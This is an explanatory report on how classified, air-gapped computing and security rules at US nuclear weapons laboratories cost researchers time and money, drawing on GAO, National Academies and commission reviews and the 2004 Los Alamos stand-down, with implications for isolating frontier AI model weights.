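# Research Productivity Costs of Classified Scientific Computing, and What They Suggest for Isolated AI Training

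## What is a classified scientific computing system?

A classified scientific computing system is a research computer that the US government has approved to hold secret information. It sits on a separate network, and only people with a security clearance may use it. The best-known examples belong to Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons (the "weapons laboratories"). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy (DOE), oversees all three.

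Classified scientific computing systems are air-gapped. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 1)* gives the usual definition of an air gap as physical isolation from any unsecured network, including the public internet. The gap surrounds the weapons complex as a whole, so computers inside it can still connect to each other. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Connecting LANL HPC Platforms*, a Livermore scientist can log in to a classified machine at Los Alamos and copy files over SecureNet, a network that joins the laboratories' classified systems.

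The productivity lost by working this way also matters for artificial intelligence. When a company trains a frontier model (an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time), it produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Air-gapped machines would make the weights harder to copy, and the weapons laboratories have long experience of what scientists give up by working on such machines.

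### Why the weapons laboratories simulate

Until 1992, the laboratories could check a warhead design by exploding one underground. The United States then began a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing, after about 1,000 tests. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programs for Congress, explains why the tests were hard to replace. Engineers can test most of a nuclear weapon component by component, but not the nuclear explosive package, in which the detonation of one stage, the primary, drives a second. The process is very brief, reaches extreme temperatures and pressures, and is so tightly coupled that parts of it occur only in a nuclear explosion. The old test records help less than their number suggests, because most tests measured broad indicators such as explosive yield and few collected data on the uncertainties in a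 particular part.

In *Navigating a career in secret physics* (Scoles, 2019), Los Alamos astrophysicist Chris Fryer compares the problem to having to say whether a phone works when you are allowed to test its pieces but never the whole phone. Researchers therefore have to simulate how the pieces work together. DOE set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program for this purpose in 1993, and NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program supplies the machines and codes. The three laboratories use the simulations and non-nuclear experiments to assess the stockpile every year and certify to the president that nuclear testing does not need to resume.

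In 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that one of the largest calculations can take weeks to months on an exascale computer, a machine that performs a billion billion operations per second. Lynx, a new Livermore cluster that supports the same program, will handle some classified workloads, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

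The moratorium may not last. President Trump said on 30 October 2025 that he intended to resume nuclear tests (Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026), and a State Department official has defended the preparations (Defense Daily, *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*). However, the underground experiment that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 was non-nuclear and used chemical explosives.

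### One task, inside and outside

Suppose a physicist joins Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to simulate how an aging part changes the behavior of a warhead's primary. She first needs a Q clearance, the DOE clearance that gives access to nuclear weapons secrets. According to a Livermore job posting, this requires US citizenship and a federal background investigation, and she becomes subject to random drug tests. Even with the clearance, she may see only the secrets her own task requires, under a rule called need to know.

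The researcher then needs an account. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Account Setup* directs her to request an authorization that fits her part of the organization before she requests an account on a machine such as El Capitan, the laboratory's flagship classified supercomputer. She sets her initial password in person at a help desk, or receives it by US mail if she works elsewhere.

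A user can connect to the classified machines only from a specific network. If that network does not reach her own office, she has to walk to a shared office, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Access Prerequisites* describes as a temporary place to work. At Los Alamos she might enter a vault-type room, a secure room for classified documents, parts and network equipment. GAO found in 2008 that Los Alamos had stopped letting cleared people hold the door to such rooms for one another and required each person to swipe a badge. It was also searching more of the people who left.

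A researcher using a classified system has no internet access at the terminal, so she can't look up an error message, download a library from a public code repository or write to a friend at a university who knows the method. The computing itself is ordinary. She edits an input file, submits a job to a queue and reads the output when the job finishes.

Output from a classified system stays there unless a reviewer approves its release. Scoles explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about atomic energy is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone creates it. To move even a text file to an unclassified system, a researcher needs special authorization, and a colleague trained in classification must inspect and approve the file. The review has no set length, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells users to allow another one to two hours after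 it for the transfer. Papers and talks go through a similar check, since classification staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory review documents to keep protected information from people without authorization.

Nobody may run the warhead problem on an open system, so a fair comparison is a problem with similar physics, such as the collision of two neutron stars. To simulate that, a scientist takes an online course and applies for an account on Livermore's open facility, whose machines include Tuolumne. Non-citizens can apply with extra paperwork, and partners at universities such as Stanford and MIT can apply too. Most machines in the facility's collaboration zone are reachable from the public internet. When gravitational-wave detectors picked up a neutron-star collision in August 2017, Fryer's team worked on it with scientists around the world and published what they found.

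Open work at a weapons laboratory still carries some restrictions. Fryer's team could release the data that its atomic physics codes generated but not the codes themselves, which are under export control. Part of Livermore's open facility is also behind a private network. A comparison of open and classified work is therefore between less security and more, with no unrestricted baseline.

### How much of a weapons laboratory is classified

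GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) gives the fullest count. Congress asked GAO how much each of the laboratory's programs relied on classified resources after a contract employee took classified material out of the laboratory in 2006. Los Alamos then had a budget of about $2.7 billion, some 13,000 employees, 111 vault-type rooms and around 9 million classified documents. It ran five computer networks, one of which, the "red" network, handled classified information.

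Los Alamos identified 633 facilities, of which 94 (about 15 percent) had access to the red network. GAO also determined each facility's primary user, meaning the group of programs that occupied the most space. The table leaves out facilities with no clear primary user.

| Program group at Los Alamos | Direct budget, fiscal 2007 | Full-time-equivalent staff | Red-network facilities where it was primary user |
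|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons science | about $1.5 billion | about 3,400 | 75 |
| Threat reduction (nonproliferation and related work) | about $225 million | over 480 | 5 |
| Fundamental science and energy | about $151 million | over 380 | 3 |

Classified computing was concentrated in weapons work. That work received more than half of the laboratory's funding, but most buildings had no classified terminal. The laboratory also did $462 million of work for other agencies and outside organizations, on subjects ranging from infectious disease to space missions.

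The divide is less clear among people. More than a quarter of career employees worked in more than one major program area, and officials told GAO that many had first learned the skills for weapons work in fundamental science. Physical security also extended beyond the red network. At least 365 facilities were wholly inside areas secure enough for classified documents, and the fundamental science programs used 103 facilities with protection above the basic level, so a biologist doing unclassified research could still work in a building with controlled entry. Some of the burden of security at a weapons laboratory therefore falls on open research, and a study that only compared the laboratory's classified and unclassified staff would miss it.

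GAO counted buildings rather than hours, so a building with one red terminal counts as much as a hall of supercomputers. The laboratory was extending the red network to more buildings at the time, so the count of 94 is probably too low for later years. The count measures reliance on classified resources, not how productive people were while using them.

### Productivity, and why it is hard to measure

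Research productivity is output per unit of staff time and money. Laboratory managers have long known that security can lower it. In the slides *The Los Alamos Super Vault Type Room*, Kent (2008) wondered whether the design of a new, more tightly controlled kind of vault would "still allow a productive work environment".

Classified computing hampers research in four main ways. The Livermore physicist loses time to badge checks, account requests and reviews, and in extreme cases loses weeks to a stand-down, when managers suspend a laboratory's work after a safety or security failure, as the Los Alamos director did in 2004. Her software may be old because of tooling lag, the time between a tool's release on open systems and its availability on a classified one. Her collaboration is limited because she can discuss the work only with people who have both the clearance and the need to know. Hiring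 is harder because her employer can offer the job only to citizens who will accept the investigation and the secrecy.

None of these converts directly into lost output. If security procedures take two hours of a researcher's 40-hour week, she has lost 5 percent of her time. But she may have lost almost no output if a long job was running anyway, or much more than 5 percent if the interruption came between having an idea and trying it.

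Measuring the output directly is harder still, since most of it is secret. Scoles describes Fryer and his colleagues writing private papers that nobody outside could cite, and a count of publications would omit that work. There is also no open laboratory that designs warheads and could serve as a control. University astrophysics is the closest comparison, but its standards of care differ. Fryer said that when he is wrong by a factor of ten in astrophysics, he hasn't killed anybody. If weapons codes take longer to finish, the extra checking may explain the delay as well as the air gap does.

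Productivity losses from security are also mixed with losses from other causes, so blaming secrecy for all of them would overstate its effect. According to GAO, the 2004 stand-down dealt only "in part" with security. The National Academies committee attributed the laboratories' hiring trouble to limits on foreign recruits, but also to a small supply of US graduate students and to better pay, greater resources and more flexible conditions in industry. The committee did not say in its summary how much each cause contributed.

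### Kinds of evidence

Audited figures deserve the most trust. GAO checked the reliability of the Los Alamos data before using them. But auditors count what an organization already records, such as dollars, buildings and days of closure, so their figures omit experiments that nobody thought of because two people never talked.

*Classified Concierge at Your Service* (Rogers, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) presents a 2012 survey of users of Sandia's classified network. About a third appear to have rated its performance low, and about a fifth appear to have rated its availability low. These ratings are opinions, and they come without a matching survey of the open network for comparison. The same slides list a lack of funding and little long-term planning among the network's problems in 2011, which would have annoyed users of an open network too.

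Committees such as those of the National Academies draw on wide experience and can weigh factors that no one has measured. Their judgements are still opinions, often from people with a stake in the laboratories' budgets, and seldom include numerical estimates. Anecdotes help show how a productivity loss arises but are poor evidence of its size. Vice's *Inside the Government's Quantum Computing Summer School* describes a day when the internet failed at Los Alamos. The students, whose work was not classified, were frustrated at first but then spent the day doing calculations at a whiteboard. One of them, the physicist Zoe Holmes, did not describe the day as simply a loss, so the story could be used to argue either that losing the connection hurt their work or that it did not.

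A controlled comparison would settle how much classified computing reduces productivity. It would give similar scientists the same code and hardware, put half of them behind the air gap, and record how long each took to reach a correct result. This looks feasible, since Livermore keeps unclassified companions to some of its classified machines. No such comparison appears in GAO's two reviews, the National Academies summary or the Sandia slides. That is weak evidence that none exists, because a laboratory could have run one and classified the result. Without such a comparison, any single percentage for the productivity loss is an estimate based on partial figures and judgement.

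## How much working time do security rules take?

There is no controlled comparison, so most of the evidence on lost time comes from outside panels that visited the weapons laboratories and asked people about their work. Several panels concluded that security rules were holding research back. They gave examples and proposed reforms, but they rarely tried to estimate how many hours were lost.

### The missing hard drives

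On 7 May 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives were missing from a vault. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which finds and disables nuclear devices, and held information that could help someone design a nuclear weapon. They turned up on 16 June behind a photocopier, inside the secure area but outside the vault. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked two former members of Congress to review how this had happened.

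For *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, Baker and Hamilton (2000) interviewed dozens of people inside and outside DOE, sent out a questionnaire, and visited Los Alamos and Sandia. In August they held two roundtables at Los Alamos, where members of the search team and of X Division, which designs nuclear weapons, could speak without being named. They did not try to identify a culprit or judge DOE security as a whole.

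They concluded that the incident had a "devastating effect" on the laboratory's morale and productivity. They measured neither, and most of the causes they described were not everyday rules. Staff told them about FBI agents and crime-scene tape in their offices, colleagues called before a grand jury, and people taking second mortgages to pay lawyers. The laboratory was also recovering from a fire and from the federal investigation of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, over his handling of nuclear secrets. The finding is therefore evidence of how much a security failure can disrupt a laboratory, but we can learn little from it about how much of an ordinary week goes to badge checks and forms.

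Staff also complained about everyday rules. One called the guidance "routinely inconsistent and frequently absurd", and another said people were inventing senseless rules at the division or group level. Baker and Hamilton thought DOE's written policies were generally rigorous, but worried that the number of them had made them needlessly confusing. Rules often changed without anyone consulting the people who had to follow them, sometimes apparently in response to pressure from Congress or the press.

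Some staff wanted tighter security. One employee asked the laboratory to keep people with an L clearance, a lower level than Q, out of the building because he did not want to work where colleagues couldn't speak freely. Stricter entry rules might have saved him working time.

A year earlier, another panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, had judged the laboratories much more harshly. It analyzed about 115 investigations and reports from 1979 to 1999, found chronic security problems at all the weapons laboratories, and complained that reviewers had raised critical flaws "over and over and over". If the panel was right, the laboratories needed more security, regardless of how much of their scientists' time it took.

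The two views are compatible, because a rule can take up time without protecting anything. The rules at Los Alamos required staff to report the missing drives within eight hours, yet senior managers did not hear about them for more than three weeks. Baker and Hamilton therefore recommended both more security, including bar codes on disks and stricter sign-out procedures for vaults, and less friction. They wanted DOE to consult staff before changing rules, keep the rules consistent between laboratories, and end a "zero tolerance" policy that made people afraid to report mistakes. They also suggested sending data over secure links instead of carrying hard drives into the field, which they thought would improve security and reduce paperwork.

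### Why a bathroom break could end a calculation

The report's most concrete example is about computing. Baker and Hamilton wrote that some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. They did not name the rule responsible. The most likely explanation is that employees were not allowed to leave a classified session unattended, and logging out stopped any program that was running.

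Suppose a physicist works under such a rule, nobody else can watch her terminal, and she can sit there for three hours at most. She can finish a two-hour program if she starts it within the first hour, but she can never finish a four-hour one. The rule barely affects her short programs but makes long ones impossible, so a survey of the minutes she lost per day could miss the main damage.

The rule also wastes computer time, because the machine can now run only while she is at her desk. If she works 40 hours a week, it sits idle for at least 76 percent of the 168 hours it could otherwise run.

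Most ways around the problem also take time. She could write and test code that saves the program's progress and resumes it later, but a ten-hour calculation would then take four sittings over two working days, when it might otherwise have run overnight. A colleague could take over the terminal during breaks, but would need permission to see the work and would lose time of her own.

A better solution is to let programs run with nobody logged in, as the job queues on the laboratories' supercomputers already do. The bathroom-break problem was therefore probably worst for programs that ran on desktop machines or needed someone to respond while they ran. A screen lock that left the program running would have fixed much of it, if security staff had accepted one. The data could have stayed just as secret on the same isolated network, so the lost time seems to come from the design of the rule and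 not from the secrecy.

### One set of rules for very different laboratories

Richardson also set up the Commission on Science and Security in October 2000. It is often called the Hamre Commission after its chairman, John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its 19 members came from science, universities, the military, intelligence and law enforcement. They visited DOE laboratories, and their review covered all of the department's laboratories, including those that did no classified work.

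By the time the commission reported in 2002, Spencer Abraham had become energy secretary. He had asked the commission to reject the idea that more security must mean worse science and to look for ways to get more of both. This was a sensible request for a reform panel, but it makes the panel a less useful judge of how much science is lost to an unavoidable security measure.

The Commission on Science and Security's main complaint about time was administration. It said DOE's labor-intensive, paper-based security systems placed unnecessary burdens on managers and scientists. Disputes between DOE's offices took up "an inordinate amount of time". Hamre added in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that DOE had imposed its new measures on the whole department, so laboratories with few secrets had to follow rules written in response to scandals at Los Alamos.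 He compared the sensitive work to a few islands in an ocean of unclassified science, and said DOE was trying to guard the whole ocean.

In *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*, Witkowsky, the commission's director, also blamed the quality of the rules. She described the procedures that followed the scandals as well-intentioned but "poorly engineered", and said they were undermining creativity and innovation.

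The commission's executive summary does not estimate the hours or dollars lost. The commission found that DOE's spending on security did not take into account the scientific opportunities lost because of the measures, so the department may have had no figure for the commission to collect.

The commission's main remedy was "risk-based" security, which means spending the most effort on the secrets whose leak would do the most damage. It wanted each laboratory director to be responsible for both science and security, so that the same person would have to weigh one against the other. It also recommended biometric identification, such as fingerprint or eye scans, to make access checks stronger and quicker. It was not asking for weaker protection, and it said DOE gave computer security too little priority.

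DOE said it had begun carrying out 39 of the 45 recommendations, according to AIP's *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002). Witkowsky wrote at about the same time that it was too early to measure results.

### Thousands of requirements

Ten years later, a new National Research Council panel described many of the same problems in *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012). The report presents the management findings from a study of the quality of science at the weapons laboratories. Congress had ordered the study partly because members worried about the effects of new management contracts at Los Alamos and Livermore.

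At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *National Nuclear Security Administration Management of Its National Security Laboratories* (2012), the review committee's co-chairs, Charles Shank and Kumar Patel, said that members had visited all three laboratories, heard from managers and staff, held open comment sessions, and read contracts and performance evaluations. They concluded that the relationship between NNSA and the laboratories was broken. NNSA no longer trusted the laboratories to run their own operations, so its officials checked individual decisions.

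The committee called this "transactional" oversight. Under it, a laboratory that does 100 similar experiments a year could need 100 separate approvals. The committee preferred to have the laboratory adopt one procedure and let officials audit how well it worked, which might mean approving the procedure once and inspecting a few experiments. This takes less time, but officials have to trust the laboratory with the experiments they don't inspect.

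The strongest testimony about lost time came from Shank in the House Armed Services Committee's *Governance, Oversight, and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2012). He said a scientist had told him there were so many rules that the scientist could no longer do his work. This is one unnamed person's account, and Shank did not say which rules were responsible or how many hours they took.

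At the same hearing the chairman cited figures from George Miller, a former director of Livermore. NNSA had found in a 2007 review that the laboratories were subject to 113 directives containing 7,752 separate requirements. The number of directives rose to 160 in 2009 and had fallen to around 131 by the time of the hearing. These counts are a poor guide to working time because they cover many subjects besides security, and because one requirement might take a minute a year while another delays an experiment by a month.

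Charles McMillan, then the director of Los Alamos, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a new way of assessing computer security risk might reduce the documents needed to operate a computer system from a bookshelf to a single binder. The people who run the systems would presumably save the most time. Researchers would benefit if a new system got approval sooner, but McMillan did not estimate by how much.

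The committee also reported a bias against experimental work, with fear of mistakes and the effort of getting approval discouraging people from doing experiments at all. Time sheets would not show this loss, because someone who decides against an experiment spends no time on it.

Some of the worries that prompted the study were weaker than expected. The committee found no morale crisis caused by the new contractors. The new contracts cost significantly more than the old ones, but the committee attributed this mainly to fees, state taxes and pensions. It thought that safety and security at the laboratories had improved enough to no longer need special attention. It recommended that NNSA and each laboratory agree in writing on who decides what, and report to Congress on their progress every year for five years. The head of NNSA's local office and the laboratory's managers would also jointly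 choose which checks to drop.

But dropping a rule does not always save time. Charles Curtis, a member of the committee and a former deputy secretary of energy, told the House Armed Services Committee that a board he chaired had earlier moved much of the detail in DOE's regulations from the mandatory text to an appendix. The laboratories and their overseers kept following all of it because neither trusted the other to accept a departure from the old rules.

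Eugene Aloise of GAO disagreed with the committee's diagnosis at the same hearing. He accepted that micromanagement wastes money, but said the problems GAO kept finding came from ineffective oversight, not excessive oversight. In his view, weak supervision and a laboratory culture that did not put safety and security first had contributed to past shutdowns. Each side was inclined toward its own view, since the committee heard largely from people who had to follow the rules and GAO's job was to look for failures. Neither measured how long compliance took.

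The next broad review was less specific to weapons work. Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), who served on a commission on the effectiveness of DOE's national laboratories, wrote that the laboratories had not realized their full potential. They were judging the whole system, not estimating how much productivity is lost to security.

### What $433 million bought

The money spent on security is easier to count than the working time. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) reports that Los Alamos spent about $433 million, in 2009 dollars, on its classified network from fiscal 2001 to fiscal 2008. Annual spending rose from about $20 million to $80 million. At the time of the report, the network had more than 3,900 computers and other devices and about 3,800 users.

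| What Los Alamos paid for | Cost, fiscal 2001–2008 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, including maintenance and buildings | $322 million | 74% |
| Extending the classified network across the laboratory | $48 million | 11% |
| Core computer security program | $45 million | 10% |
| Special projects, such as software that checks documents for hidden secrets before release | $19 million | 4% |

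Most of the $433 million went to computing power that the laboratory would have needed on an open network too, so the total is not the cost of secrecy. A single supercomputer, Roadrunner, cost about $98 million. The core security program and the special projects together cost $64 million, or about 15 percent of the total.

The money for extending the network is harder to categorize. Every high-profile security incident at Los Alamos had involved portable media such as disks, so the laboratory moved information from these onto the network. Extending the network was a security measure, but it may also have saved time for people who could now reach it from more buildings.

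In fiscal 2008, the core program and special projects cost $7.3 million, or about $1,900 per user. If we assume that an hour of a user's time costs the laboratory $200, a user who lost 12 minutes a week to security, or about ten hours a year, would cost the laboratory about as much as the security program did. So even if GAO's figures are right, they probably leave out the larger part of the cost. They also omit some management work, such as writing policies and self-assessments, because Los Alamos could not separate its spending on this work for the classified network from its spending for the unclassified one.

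GAO told Congress in 2008 that Los Alamos had budgeted nearly $200 million for physical and computer security in fiscal 2007, at most about a tenth of the laboratory's budget. This broader figure also leaves out the time scientists spent waiting for approvals or filling in forms.

Despite this spending, GAO found significant weaknesses in the classified network. Los Alamos did not always manage passwords securely, and it gave users more access than their work required. Some of the fixes GAO recommended would have added to the workload, such as marking the classification level of documents on the network and keeping an inventory of files.

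Laboratory managers also wanted security to be funded, even though they objected to the paperwork. In 2006 the directors of all three weapons laboratories protested against proposed cuts to computer security, saying the cuts would create unacceptable risk. In fiscal 2008 Los Alamos asked NNSA for $27 million to protect its classified and unclassified systems and received $18 million. Wanting more money and less paperwork was consistent, since better tools can replace some manual checks.

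### Secrecy or badly designed rules?

Some of the lost time comes from secrecy itself. However well DOE wrote its rules, a researcher would still have to get a clearance, work on a separate network and have someone review her results before releasing them. Other losses come from choices DOE and the laboratories made about how to run security, such as changing rules without warning, using paper forms, requiring approval for every small decision, and protecting information that doesn't need it. Overlapping authority adds to the problem. Baker and Hamilton counted at least five major DOE offices involved in security at Los Alamos, on top of NNSA, DOE's regional offices, the University of California and the laboratory's own managers.

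Most of the examples in these reviews are of the second kind. The reviewers were asked to recommend reforms, so they concentrated on things that DOE could change. They had little reason to report that an air-gapped terminal has no internet access. Scientists who have worked behind an air gap for 20 years may also stop noticing how much time it takes, and complain only when a rule changes. The reviews therefore probably understate how much time secrecy itself takes, as opposed to bad rules.

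Laboratories also can't expect to avoid all the time lost to bad rules. GAO listed security lapses at Los Alamos in 1999, 2000, 2003, 2004 and 2006, and officials often responded with new demands. Richardson ordered new controls on vaults within days of the hard drives' recovery, and in 2007 a later secretary ordered 14 specific actions. If breaches happen every few years and each one brings new rules, frequent changes are a normal part of running a secret laboratory. A planner who counts only the time that perfect rules would take will probably underestimate the loss.

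## What does it cost when a security failure stops the work?

A security failure can also stop research altogether. On 16 July 2004 Peter Nanos, the director of Los Alamos, suspended almost all work at the laboratory, and some of it did not fully resume for ten months. The chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked GAO what the stand-down had cost. GAO's response, *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), shows that the cost of an interruption is hard to estimate even when auditors can see the accounts.

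Two events came just before the stand-down. On 7 July, staff taking an inventory could not find two classified computer disks. A week later, a laser partly blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials told GAO that employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what had happened. Managers also pointed to a longer-term rise in reportable safety, security and environmental incidents, from 81 in fiscal 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004.

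According to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004), Nanos told employees that the University of California could lose its contract to run Los Alamos if the laboratory's "cowboys" committed one more stupid act. The laboratory suspended 23 people during the investigations, 19 of them over the disks.

### Which work restarted first

Managers and NNSA's local office divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level based on how much harm an accident or security breach could do to employees, the laboratory or the community.

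| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Share approved to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 341 | Administration, unclassified computer work | 75% by 31 July 2004, all by 18 August |
| 2 (moderate) | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial work | 83% by 25 October, all by 16 December |
| 3 (high) | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or removable classified media | 21% by 25 October, 47% by 16 December, 78% by 3 February 2005 |

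To restart low-risk work, supervisors had to meet each employee individually and make sure everyone had done the required reading and training. Riskier work needed a self-assessment, a review by senior managers and NNSA officials, and approval from both the director and the head of NNSA's local office. Work with removable classified media, such as disks and hard drives, also needed the approval of the deputy secretary of energy. The self-assessments revealed 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait.

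Managers could keep an activity running during the stand-down by declaring it essential and continuing it under special NNSA supervision. They did this for a shipment of nuclear fuel to France, because officials expected a delay to set the project back several years and add $1 billion to its cost. The stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, when the last of these exempted activities passed its review.

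### $121 million or $370 million?

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, while NNSA calculated an upper bound of $370 million. Both started from the salaries and benefits of the laboratory's roughly 375 cost centers, its accounting units, but they disagreed about when a cost center counted as stopped.

GAO illustrated the difference with a hypothetical cost center whose labor costs $10,000 a day. Its staff spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk and 10 percent on high-risk. Los Alamos stopped counting each share of the labor cost once that kind of work resumed, while NNSA counted the full $10,000 a day until all the work had resumed.

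| What has resumed | Daily cost, Los Alamos method | Daily cost, NNSA method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk work | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose this unit spends 20 working days in the first state, 60 in the second and 40 in the third. Los Alamos would put the cost at $600,000, and NNSA would put the cost of the same stoppage at $1.2 million.

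The other big difference was overhead. Los Alamos counted the cost of support staff, such as human resources, only while their own work was suspended. NNSA added the full cost of support for every stopped research program, which came to $154 million. Including the support it left out would have raised Los Alamos's estimate to about $155 million.

GAO accepted neither figure, mainly because nobody had recorded how employees spent their time. The laboratory's chief financial officer said recording it would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes, and training people to use them would have delayed the restart. Los Alamos therefore relied on managers' estimates of how their staff divided their time. These may have been wrong, because some scientists who couldn't do their usual experiments wrote papers or worked through a backlog of low-risk projects instead. The laboratory's cost estimate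 also left out some of the work of restarting, including the time the 15-member review board spent on it over four months or more.

NNSA officials agreed that their own figure was too high, since it treated people as idle for months after they had gone back to most of their work. They had asked Los Alamos to correct its time sheets back to October 2004. The laboratory replied that this would take about 16,000 hours and $1.6 million, and that the result would probably be no more accurate. Neither estimate of the stand-down's cost included fixing the 3,047 remaining problems or later program delays. In March 2006, NNSA told the contractors at Los Alamos and six other sites to set up separate codes for any future stand-down, as GAO had recommended.

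The recorded cost was probably between $155 million and $370 million. Los Alamos spent about $2 billion in fiscal 2004, so this equals roughly four to ten weeks of its spending. But that doesn't mean it lost four to ten weeks of research. In the Los Angeles Times' *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure*, Nanos pointed out that employees had still come to work and spent their time on safety training and management reviews, which the laboratory normally does in smaller amounts. Some of this presumably replaced training they would have needed later anyway.

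### Which projects fell behind

Los Alamos's supercomputers kept running during the stand-down, and scientists at Livermore and other laboratories could use them, but Los Alamos scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September. The head of simulation said his program missed 3 of its 13 milestones for fiscal 2004 as a result, and completed them in November 2004 and March 2005. His staff caught up by regularly working overtime, doing low-risk tasks early and giving up the spare time in their schedules. They also finished an overdue review of software quality.

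Experimental programs reported delays to 10 of 28 milestones. The refurbishment of the W76, a Navy warhead, reached its final design review three months late. The laboratory expected to finish repairs to a large X-ray facility for testing mock weapons six months later than it had planned before the stand-down.

The effects spread to other sites. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, which cost $75,000 each, because Los Alamos could not supply a part. The Pantex plant in Texas finished one safety analysis about three months late and another about six months late, mainly because the two sites exchanged the data on removable classified media.

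Delays to threat-reduction programs are harder to attribute to the stand-down. Los Alamos's work on satellite sensors for detecting nuclear explosions fell four months behind, partly because of a parts recall across the space industry. Tests of radiation detectors for US borders were more than five months late, but the test site had suspended its nuclear work for separate reasons a week before the general stand-down. According to NNSA, however, the stand-down added $14 million to the cost of designing a plant to dismantle the plutonium cores of surplus weapons.

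Managers at NNSA and Los Alamos said that almost all the affected programs had recovered by the end of fiscal 2005. Managers have a reason to tell auditors they are back on schedule, but Navy officials also expected the laboratory to meet its main warhead deadlines. The weapons programs had changed only one major delivery date.

Still, programs can lose something even when they get back on schedule. They dropped less important tests and gave scientists less time to study results, which left less room to respond if a test went wrong. One plan required the laboratory to make 12 months' worth of plutonium cores in 10 months. GAO reported that early test results had matched predictions, so the extra risk had not caused trouble by then.

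Milestones are also a poor measure of lost time in research that has no deadlines. GAO described the effect on chemistry, environmental and energy research as minimal, partly because individual scientists ran many of these projects without critical delivery dates. A chemist on such a project could lose a month without missing a milestone. The best figure for this kind of research comes from the laboratory's high-magnetic-field facility, where visiting researchers lost at least 135 days of magnet time and Los Alamos flew several groups home.

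### The disks that never existed

By mid-August 2004, news reports were suggesting that the missing disks had never existed, and DOE and FBI investigations later confirmed this. Mason's *'Missing' top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed* quotes a January 2005 memo in which Deputy Energy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow explained that staff had entered bar codes for disks they expected to make but never made. According to GAO, the employees responsible later falsified inventory records to hide the mistake.

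The stand-down was therefore partly a response to a false alarm. Staff could not tell a stolen disk from a bookkeeping error without searching the laboratory's more than 2,000 safes and vaults. The stoppage continued even after the laboratory learned that no secrets had been lost, because by then it was trying to fix its whole system for handling removable classified media. The last storage library for such media did not get approval to open until 27 January 2005.

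NNSA (2005) considered the failure serious even without a leak. It cut the University of California's management fee for fiscal 2004 to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million, citing safety failures as well as poor control of classified material. As a judgement about record-keeping, this seems reasonable to me, because a laboratory that lists disks it doesn't have might also fail to notice that someone has taken one.

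### A six-week halt at other sites

On 23 July 2004, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham extended the halt on removable classified media to the whole department, though he said there was no evidence of the same problems elsewhere. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) required each site to count every accountable item, meaning any that held the more sensitive classified information. Before restarting, sites also had to put these items under trained custodians, set up a formal checkout process and pass an independent check.

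Almost all sites resumed work within six weeks. Those outside Los Alamos reported costs of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia. GAO could not verify these figures, most of which were estimates. They mainly covered inventories, training, new procedures and the destruction of unused items, so they probably omit much of the cost of research that scientists could not do during the stoppage.

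Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia restarts CREM operations* reports that staff there checked about 14,000 items and accounted for all of them. This works out at about $190 per item. During the search, NNSA's Albuquerque offices did discover a discrepancy in the records of three electronic copies of a classified document (NNSA, 2004).

The inventory led to a lasting change in how Los Alamos stored its removable classified media. The laboratory had already cut its collection from more than 80,000 pieces to about 35,000 after other items went missing in 2003. During the stand-down it destroyed about 15,000 more and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries run by security specialists. This left fewer pieces to lose or count, but it also added a small amount of recurring work that continued after the stoppage ended. Scientists who needed a disk had to get it from a custodian, and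 custodians had to take inventory every day until NNSA allowed weekly checks in February 2005.

### How much of the cost was due to secrecy?

Much of the $155 million to $370 million cost was due to safety, so the full amount should not be treated as a cost of classified work. The 11 incidents that GAO lists as contributing to the director's decision were all accidents or near misses, such as burns, radiation exposures and electric shocks. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), NNSA's deputy head, Jerry Paul, called inattention to safety a greater problem than the supposedly missing disks.

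The restart times give a better idea of how much secrecy lengthened the interruption. All the low-risk work, including unclassified computing, had approval to resume within five weeks, while classified computing took about two months. Assuming both would otherwise have restarted together, classification roughly doubled the interruption for people who worked at computers.

Work with removable classified media was in the high-risk group, which had the longest delays, and some of that work waited more than six months. But the group also included work with plutonium and other hazardous materials, so its average delay does not measure the effect of secrecy. The Pantex analyses are clearer evidence of that effect because the shared data were mostly stuck on media nobody could use.

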